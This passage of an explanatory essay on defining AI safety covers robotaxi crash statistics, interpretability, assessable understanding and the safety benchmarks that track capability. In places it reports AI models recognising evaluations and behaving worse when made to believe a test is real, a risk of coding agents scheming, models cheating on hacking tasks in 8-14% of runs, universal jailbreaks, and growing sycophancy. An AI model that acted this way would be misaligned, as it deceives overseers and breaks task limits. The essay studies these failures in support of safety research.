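| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
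| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

A company has an interest in such results, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Nobody can therefore calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

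The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes involving self-driving cars and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Given the sample size, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in deciding which crashes a person would have reported. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

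The results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on few crashes.

The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use crash reports that Waymo files itself. But regulators can investigate gaps in those reports, and the gaps in the human data are much bigger. IIHS estimates that about half of crashes by human drivers go unreported, so the errors in the data probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

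### How many miles a claim needs

Waymo's figures are strong for injuries but give no separate result for deaths. The reason is statistical, and it limits what anyone can learn from a good record.

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance *p* of a death in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An observer who has seen *n* miles without a death can reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and it satisfies

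(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show that a fleet is no worse than that, 3/n must be at most 1.09/100,000,000, so the fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, reach the same number and add that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. The 3 is the number of deaths that average human drivers would cause, on average, over 275 million miles, and when the average is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

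One death along the way changes the constant from 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to roughly 435 million miles. Two deaths make it about 578 million. And all this only shows that the fleet is no worse than people. To show that it is better, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

where *H* is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The first constant sets 95% confidence, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to prove it, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars. If it is only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator.

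Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the first calculation, but Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national death rate would also be a doubtful benchmark for city streets. Serious-injury crashes are easier to study because they are more frequent, with a human benchmark of 21 per 100 million miles, nearly 20 times the national death rate, and because the gap between Waymo and the benchmark is wide.

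These numbers are a problem for the argument for early deployment, which Kalra also helped to make. If cars were 10% safer than people, confirming the difference in deaths would take about 51 billion miles by the formula above, which no company could drive before selling the cars in large numbers. A regulator who wants to admit cars as soon as they are slightly better than people therefore has to rely on other evidence. Kalra and Paddock suggest simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, with rules that change as results come in. They accept that some uncertainty will remain even then.

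The calculation also assumes that *p* stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the data from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each, and a new version has no record when it is released. Although Waymo has the best performance data of any operator, it does not rely on that data alone. It uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is fit for the road, and the crash record as a check afterwards. It explicitly declines to infer from the record that its cars are "safe enough".

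### Who gets hurt

An average can improve while some people become worse off. A self-driving fleet might cut injuries to people in cars from 90 a year to 30 but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 20. The total would fall by half, yet the danger would double for cyclists, who may never ride in the cars. Habli asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and cases like this make that question hard to avoid.

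Advocates of judging by results can answer that harm should be published separately for each group, and that no group should do worse. Waymo would pass for the groups in its data, since injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. It also classes each crash by the worst injury to anyone in it, so it can't improve its figures by protecting only its own passengers. However, the federal crash reports don't record how many people were hurt at each level of severity, so a crash that injures five people counts the same as one that injures a single person.

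Breaking down an average also weakens the evidence for each part. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. In Austin, where Waymo also lists a 100% reduction, the expected number is about 3.6 and the chance of having none is below 3%, so the result is stronger evidence. The same problem arises with small groups of people, whose results an average often hides.

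Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among crashes of comparable seriousness from 2021 to 2024, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang included only cars with passengers, and he attributes about 42% of the apparent gap to occupancy. He also warns that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result.

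The benchmark is per mile, not per journey, so it includes the miles a robotaxi drives empty to reach a customer, even though they take nobody anywhere. This weakens the argument that an empty seat is a real reduction in harm and needs no correction. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold isn't quite right, because the effect depends on what the new miles replace. At a crash rate 80% lower, five robotaxi miles carry about the same risk as one human-driven mile. The service is a clear gain where it replaces car journeys, even with some empty driving in between. If it draws people off trains, it probably adds a few crashes.

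### Failures that human drivers don't have

A safer machine may also fail in unfamiliar ways. Jang compared the mix of crash types in federal reports of self-driving car crashes with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so he could include operators that publish none. For self-driving cars, the share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. A language model sorted the reports by type. Jang's checks suggest that its errors cannot explain the single-vehicle result, but the turning result depends more on how the model sorted the reports.

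In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas for human drivers the two happen equally often. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles.

A type of crash can make up a larger share of the total without becoming more common. In Waymo's figures, rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48% of those involving robotaxis. The robotaxis had almost half as many fewer rear-end collisions than expected, but their other injury crashes fell even further. Engineers can still use the larger share to decide what to investigate next. For instance, a robotaxi that brakes abruptly could cause another driver to hit it from behind, but would be recorded as the victim.

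Harms the comparison leaves out are more worrying. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, because police data on human drivers work the same way. If a robotaxi swerved and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. A robotaxi blocking a fire engine would not count either. The rule is fair to both robotaxis and human drivers, but it is less suited to a machine whose typical fault may be stopping in the wrong place.

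Cars that share software can also fail together. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by cyberattacks as a new danger, and a faulty update could have a similar effect. The intervals above treat crashes as independent, so they don't measure how likely such an event is. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so a single fault that caused 55 serious crashes across the fleet would cancel that entire reduction.

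Someone who judges by results would rightly reply that crashes from a fleet-wide failure would count like any others, and that ordinary drivers already kill people every day while people worry about the rarer case. But a record includes a fleet-wide failure only after it has happened, and 271 million miles without one are weak evidence about the next software update. For this danger, enforced limits on what an update can change seem more useful than more miles without a failure.

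### Better than whom?

Claims that a system performs "better" usually compare it with what people have done in the past. Habli thinks developers of medical AI put too much weight on historical and out-of-context records of clinicians' performance, which may be a poor benchmark for new or unforeseen situations. Suppose a model equals the doctors' record on ten years of chest scans, and then a new virus appears. The old scans include no cases of the disease. A doctor may notice that a scan looks unfamiliar and order more tests, but the earlier comparison gives no reason to think that the model's users will get a similar warning.

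Comparing a model with doctors' past record can mislead even without a new disease. If the doctors made their errors at the end of double shifts, their record reflects the hospital's staffing problems, and a model that beats it may still do worse than the same doctors with enough sleep.

Measuring people and machines in the same place, at the same time and on the same cases would answer part of this objection. Waymo partly does this by adjusting for city districts, although its researchers lack the data to adjust for time of day. A hospital could run a trial in which doctors with and without the model see similar patients. Such a trial would deal with records taken out of context, but it wouldn't help much with unforeseen situations, because nobody can run a trial on cases that have not yet occurred.

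People also dispute which human drivers an automated car should be compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The company says it includes them because it wants to know how its service changes the status quo, and the benchmark is right for that purpose. But a sober person deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of the fatal crashes that Kalra and Paddock considered. Removing those crashes, without subtracting the miles those drivers covered, would lower the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it matches that rate, an automated fleet would have to drive about 466 million miles without a fatality, up from 275 million.

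Waymo has tested its system's collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims, still in peer review, covering 25 million miles. It had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, a more demanding comparison because newer vehicles have better safety features.

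The benchmark also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, with much of the decline due to better vehicles. If safety is defined by comparison with the human record, a system that just beats that record in one decade could become unsafe in the next without changing. This doesn't seem absurd, since people already call a car from the 1960s unsafe, though it protects its passengers as well as it did when it was new.

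### Good outcomes in the long run

A different argument for judging safety by results comes from alignment theory, which studies how to make capable AI systems pursue what people want. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He argues that safety matters for systems strong enough to be useful, and that the aim is near-optimal long-run outcomes without disaster, not the prevention of every harm.

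The first part of his argument excludes systems that are harmless only because they can't do much. A designer learns nothing from them about how to make a powerful system safe. The second part changes what counts as failure. An AGI that directs medical research could still be safe in this sense if its trials caused some side effects on the way to curing a major disease, just as people call a vaccination programme safe although a few patients react badly. An AGI that never hurt anyone but left the disease uncured would fall well short. And if the system gained the power to stop people from correcting it and then used that power badly, its earlier cures would not make up for it.

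Soares's standard is stricter than the comparison with human drivers because it measures a system against the best that people could realistically hope for, so beating the average person isn't enough. It is also looser, because it tolerates small harms that a hospital or a road regulator would have to investigate. It is difficult to decide whose idea of a good outcome to use, and the patients who suffer the side effects may not accept that the long-run outcome justifies them. His view allows rules to protect these patients, but it does not treat an injury to one of them as proof that the system is unsafe.

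A harder problem is getting enough evidence. Waymo's case is persuasive because crashes are frequent enough to count and most are survivable, so engineers can learn from each one and estimate the rate more precisely as the miles accumulate. A disaster in Soares's sense might happen only once, with nobody able to correct the fault afterwards, so there may not be the many comparable trials that the 3/n rule needs. A long run of good results from weaker systems would help only if the stronger one behaved the same way, which a track record cannot establish.

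## Safety as understanding how the system works

A track record covers the cases that have already come up, and a guard covers the hazards its designers thought of. Anyone who relies on either has to assume that the next case will be similar enough to those. People who define safety as understanding think that only knowledge of how a system works can justify that assumption.

Aviation best supports this view, because a feasible amount of testing is enough for an aircraft only after engineers have studied its design. A neural network that nobody can study in this way might never hurt anyone. On this view, calling it safe would still be wrong, just as a cook would be wrong to call an unidentifiable wild mushroom safe, even if all the guests who ate it felt fine the next day. The argument is about confidence, which Habli also treats as part of safety.

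### Amodei's argument for looking inside

The best-known version of this argument about general-purpose models is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.

Amodei starts with how developers make language models. A delivery app lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody writes the part of a language model that summarises a financial document. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, and training produces billions of numbers that somehow perform the task. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where a gardener can pick the species and put up a trellis but can't dictate the exact shape.

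A model may therefore have tendencies that nobody intended or knows about. Amodei worries most that training might accidentally produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers struggle to predict such behaviour or rule it out when they can't see the mechanism behind it. He admits that this also makes it hard to prove that the danger is real. He sympathises both with people who find the theoretical arguments for it compelling and with those who find them laughable.

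Amodei thinks behavioural tests, the obvious alternative to understanding how a model works, are unreliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone was checking. He compares them to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives some evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internals so that it treated an evaluation as a real situation, it behaved worse, so testing only the unaltered model would have given too favourable a result.

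Amodei concludes that developers need to inspect the inside of a model as well. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie and weaknesses that let users trick a model into giving forbidden answers. In the later essay, he compares a model to a clockwork watch, which can tick normally even when it is about to break. Someone who opens the watch may find the weak part. In principle, an inspector could also work out what a model would do in a situation that nobody can stage as a test.

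Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on the results of the scan. If they reward a model whenever the scan finds no deception, they may produce one that deceives in ways the scan can't detect. He wants them to treat the scan like a hidden exam, and even to limit how often they use its results to adjust training.

Amodei's argument is strong for deception but weaker for faults that a model doesn't hide. A model that reads medical scans doesn't read them differently when a researcher is watching, so tests on enough patients can reveal many of its errors. The argument also depends on having a scan of the model itself that works. If that scan misses half the problems, a clean result is only modest evidence of safety, and Amodei wants several independent ways of checking.

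He calls people's ignorance of how their own AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is doubtful. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 post on the blog Hyperdimensional, people knew for a long time that steam engines worked but not why, and thermodynamics came out of the effort to explain them. This precedent shows that people use machines before they understand them, but it doesn't show that the early engines were safe.

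Another objection is that patients trust surgeons without knowing how a surgeon's brain works. Part of the answer is that people vary enormously, while AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may come from a few base models. A hidden flaw in a widely used model could therefore appear everywhere the model is used at the same time, rather than affecting only one surgeon's patients.

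### The 2027 goal

In April 2025, Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on having a reliable scan of even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely capable systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

By January 2026, Anthropic was using these methods to audit new models before release for signs of deception, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently during evaluations. It also publishes documents called system cards with new models. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability.

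The roadmap does not list the 2027 target, and Anthropic does not seem to have said whether it still stands. In the October update, Anthropic retired a related goal. In the May version, it had committed to assessing by 1 October whether its models behave in line with their constitution, the document of principles it trains them on. Anthropic planned to use interpretability in the assessments and to check its methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. It says it did some of this checking, but less than it intended, and is now reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective.

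Amodei's recent statements suggest that the target is still far off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he conceded in that essay that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he expects a slower pace to improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

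It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the target. Researchers can't know that a method detects most of a model's problems unless they know roughly how many there are. They can plant flaws in a model and count how many the method finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones that training produces by accident.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also mislead people without any tendency to deceive, for example by being right for the wrong reasons. The workshop participants in *Science of Safe AI* counted this as unsafe.

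John Zech and colleagues documented a likely case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In several comparisons, the networks did worse on these than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. They also found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's X-rays than in the others', so a network could improve its score by identifying the hospital instead of detecting signs of disease in the lungs.

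Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them showing pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000 with only 10 cases. A model that flags every X-ray from the first hospital catches 300 of the 310 cases, or 97%, without using any signs of disease. Its 700 false alarms would reveal the problem. But a model that combined the X-ray's source with some real signs of disease could do well on any test drawn from those two hospitals, then do much worse at a third.

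This is some of the evidence needed to support the workshop participants' view. A system that is right for the wrong reasons is more likely to make errors later, wherever the cue it relies on no longer accompanies the disease. According to *Science of Safe AI*, each new patient may differ from the training data, so in medicine this could happen even within the same hospital.

Zech and colleagues noticed the problem by testing the networks at other hospitals, which didn't require understanding how the networks worked. Someone who judges safety by performance can point to this, and it is a good reason to test in more than one place. But the cause of the drop in performance was not clear from the test results alone, and predicting which other hospitals would have the same trouble would require knowing what the networks were responding to.

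### Four objects of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which people can know how a system produces its outputs. Someone who asks for transparency may want to understand the model's computation, a single decision, the system in its setting, or the argument for its safety. Understanding one of these may reveal little about the others.

Amodei wants to inspect the model's computation. Full transparency would require knowing which concepts a network represents and how they combine, well enough to predict its output for any input. He gives a small example in which researchers trace how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The part of the model that represents Dallas activates the part for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Doing this for a whole model is daunting because there are so many concepts. Anthropic has identified over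 30 million in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

Understanding *a single decision* matters most to the person it affects. Amodei notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, so lenders cannot use opaque models for them. Full transparency would require disclosing the factors that produced the decision and the changes that would have reversed it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, but its model would have approved the same income at a different address. The explanation sounds reasonable but is false. To correct it, the bank needs to know how the model handled her application, but not how it would handle every other one.

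*The system in its setting* includes the people who use it, the organisations around it and the other equipment it affects. Full transparency would require knowing what people do with the outputs, what they believe the system can do, who can correct it and how all this changes over time. The computer at the English chemical reactor ran conventional software, which engineers can read line by line, but the programmers did not know how the plant would respond when the controls froze.

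The argument for an AI system's safety consists of claims, evidence and assumptions. Full transparency would let readers inspect all of these, along with any known doubts, so that they could work out which claims would fail if a piece of evidence were wrong. Even when a company publishes a 300-page safety case, there may be nobody on its board who can do this.

### Can anyone check that a decision-maker understands?

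Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues address the board's problem in their August 2026 proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understand the system, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI tools can produce a coherent document that no human understands.

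They take their definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, people understand a topic when they are committed to a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and lets them draw further conclusions.

According to Barrett and colleagues, a person deciding whether to deploy a system has to understand four things: the justification for its safety, the system in its context, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. A manager could understand the first three but not the last if, for instance, she asks whether to give an AI agent to the whole company when she should be asking whether to give it to one team.

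Under the proposal, domain experts first write an Understanding Basis, which supplements a safety case with reasons for thinking the available understanding is sufficient. They check that the argument is coherent, that evidence supports it, and that it either agrees with knowledge in related fields or explains why it differs. They also look for signs that a case is coherent only because its writers left out facts that didn't fit.

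The experts must also list their simplifications. Elgin argues that a deliberate falsehood can improve understanding if it is "true enough" for the purpose. For example, the braking calculation treats the car as slowing at a constant rate. No real brakes do exactly that, but the simplification makes it easy to see that doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, and the safety margin can cover a small error. The dry-road figure is no longer true enough in the rain. Barrett and colleagues distinguish such falsehoods from ordinary assumptions, which people accept for the sake of the analysis and which may turn out to be true.

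The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. For each of the four things, she has to show that she can follow the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how the case would change in different circumstances, challenge it and say how she would revise it. Suggested tests include defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible but flawed AI-generated argument. She can rely on other people's understanding if she explains why she is justified in trusting them.

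She also records what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she has to learn what she's missing, find someone whose understanding she can justifiably rely on, or decline to decide. Otherwise, she can leave the gap in her understanding.

This is less demanding than Amodei's position, since the four things she must understand don't include the model's computation. An executive could approve an AI whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as the argument for its safety doesn't depend on them. That seems right for a drone behind a well-verified fence, but much harder to defend for a model that is supposed to be safe because it has no tendency to deceive.

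### The two trials

A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the person who had developed it. They played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team focused on the risk of scheming, where an AI secretly pursues aims that conflict with its users' aims.

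The team considered reusing Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming, but it was a poor fit. Its claim was that scheming could not lead to severe harm when the model was deployed inside Google, and it relied on assumptions about Google's own oversight. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean harm of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

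The team therefore limited the proposal to product developers. They widened their definition of the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, which let them add more controls. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical decision to invest in further controls and evidence. A comparison with a British government report on insider threats exposed more gaps. For example, the team had not considered that the AI might influence employees to do harm.

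In the second trial, which was only a sketch, the team applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The argument is about a whole category of future systems, so the team had no particular system to measure, and it relies more on theory and indirect evidence. The team could still set out one reading of the argument and identify its less justified parts.

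The trials show that people can produce most of these documents and that the work can change a decision. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for all four things and all five abilities, but nobody took them, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the tests are practical or effective. People who pass the tests may make no better decisions than people who fail.

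The RobotCorp team also lacked evidence that the new controls would work, so they couldn't fully check how well the facts supported their argument. In a real company, a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify the chief executive's trust in that whole chain.

### Open parts and the whole system

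Some developers publish a model's weights (the internal numbers set during training), code and training data. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) uses ideas from system safety to explain why this apparent transparency may not achieve much.

They imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority community's dialect. It publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a licence that lets anyone study and change them. The organisation hopes that local teachers and developers will adapt the model and that the community will gain more control over its technology.

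The plan could still fail even though every part is open. The community may not know what "open source" means, or may face restrictive rules on its digital infrastructure. Experts may never discuss the technology in the community's dialect. If someone else owns the training data, later versions may not be open. Local institutions might adapt the model at first but then lack the money and staff to maintain it. Paris and Rismani distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence, from what people can actually do with it and from the benefits they hope to get. For example, someone may have a licence to modify a model but be unable to afford the computing power to do so.

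Understanding a model is also not enough to establish that the system is safe. Publishing a model's billions of weights doesn't explain how it works, and even a complete explanation wouldn't show whether a teacher using the model will notice a wrong answer, or whether anyone will fix the model after she reports it.

Someone who defines safety as understanding can accept all of this, because the objection is to treating disclosure as understanding. The test should be whether particular people can predict what the system will do where they use it. Published weights can still help, since outsiders find it hard to check claims about a model they can't examine. Paris and Rismani's scenario is fictional, so it shows how openness could fail but not how often it does.

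This answer makes understanding harder to achieve and keep. Paris and Rismani stress that openness can decline after release, and the same is true of understanding. A hospital may know its diagnostic model well in January, including which errors its doctors tend to catch. If half of those doctors have left by June and the supplier has updated the model, the hospital has to redo much of the work of understanding it.

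## Does better performance make a system safer?

Suppliers usually update a diagnostic model because the new version performs better. If better performance always made a system safer, a hospital could install the update without redoing any of its work to understand the model.

### Fewer plain mistakes

Many accidents result from simple errors, and more capable systems make fewer of them. With better software, the Uber car in Arizona would probably have recognised the pedestrian in time to stop, and Waymo's crash figures suggest that good driving prevents injuries across a fleet.

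General-purpose systems have also become better at completing tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the systems' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40% about two years later. An agent that fails at fewer tasks should also delete fewer files by mistake.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in realistic browsing and office settings. It reports that Astra was much less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. But OpenAI also changed Astra's training specifically to improve such behaviour, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from greater ability.

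Safeguards raise the same difficulty. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, but needed hours several model generations later. Newer models are harder to misuse in this respect, though AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Developers build these safeguards deliberately, and a more capable model without them would not have resisted as long.

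As with robotaxi miles, heavier use can cancel out a lower rate of mistakes, unless people would have made more mistakes on the same work. A company may also trust a better agent with more important tasks, such as moving money. Each mistake then does more harm, and a comparison based on the old tasks no longer applies.

A higher average score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". These systems can answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from a basic error in a long task. A user who has watched a system solve hard problems may not think to check its work on easy ones.

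### Which safety scores rise with capability

Developers often publish results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness or fairness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how closely these results follow a model's general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They started by giving each model a capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weights *w* (of a fixed overall size) that spread the models' weighted totals as widely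 as possible. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total over all the benchmarks *j*:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders match exactly, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. Where necessary, they reversed a benchmark's scale so that a higher score always meant safer. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. They treated anything below 40% as low.

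| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
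| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied rose closely with capability, but the exceptions matter more for safety. More capable models recognised right and wrong better in the ETHICS questions, but they behaved no better in the games and flattered users more. They also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge usually measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without checking each benchmark.

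Their analysis of calibration shows how a safety measure can end up measuring ability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that always claims 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 95% and is right 95% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a calibration error to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. That average is 0.21 for the 70% model and 0.0475 for the 95% model, so the more accurate model gets the better score although the two are equally well calibrated. Across the language models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

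Ren and colleagues propose that work should count as AI safety research only if experiments can separate its goals from general gains in capability. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim to have made a model safer only if its safety improved by more than its general progress would explain.

This rule is sensible for giving credit to research but would be a poor test of whether a system is safe. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions about medicines, their users are less likely to come to harm, even if nobody set out to make the models safer. The high correlations therefore partly support the claim that better performance makes systems safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models do, and conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that will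 remain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of the field would still include research on truthfulness, because that research aims to reduce harm.

The correlations are also less precise than they look. With 26 models, a correlation of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of about −6% to 64%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several of the models come from the same families and so resemble each other. This doesn't affect which side of the 40% line the very high and very low correlations fall on, but some benchmarks near the line could belong on either side.

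### Newer models

The models in the study are more than two years old, and most people used them to answer questions rather than to carry out long tasks. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, comes closest to a new test. It compares how often recent models break the rules of a task.

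AISI gave the models hacking exercises with a defined scope and a list of forbidden actions, and did not prompt any of them to cheat. Another language model reviewed the records for violations, so the counts are probably too low. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

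AISI found no clear trend between capability and the rate of cheating, and attributes much of the difference between models to how each developer trains them. Five models from two companies are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with the 2024 study, where gains in knowledge did not bring better behaviour. AISI adds that the consequences could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

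### When a measure becomes a target

Cheating of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Ren and colleagues quote the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a health service rewards hospitals for treating emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Staff can meet the target by working faster, but they can also keep patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock starts later. A short recorded wait was good evidence of quick treatment before the reward existed, but afterwards it may only mean that patients spent part of their wait outside.

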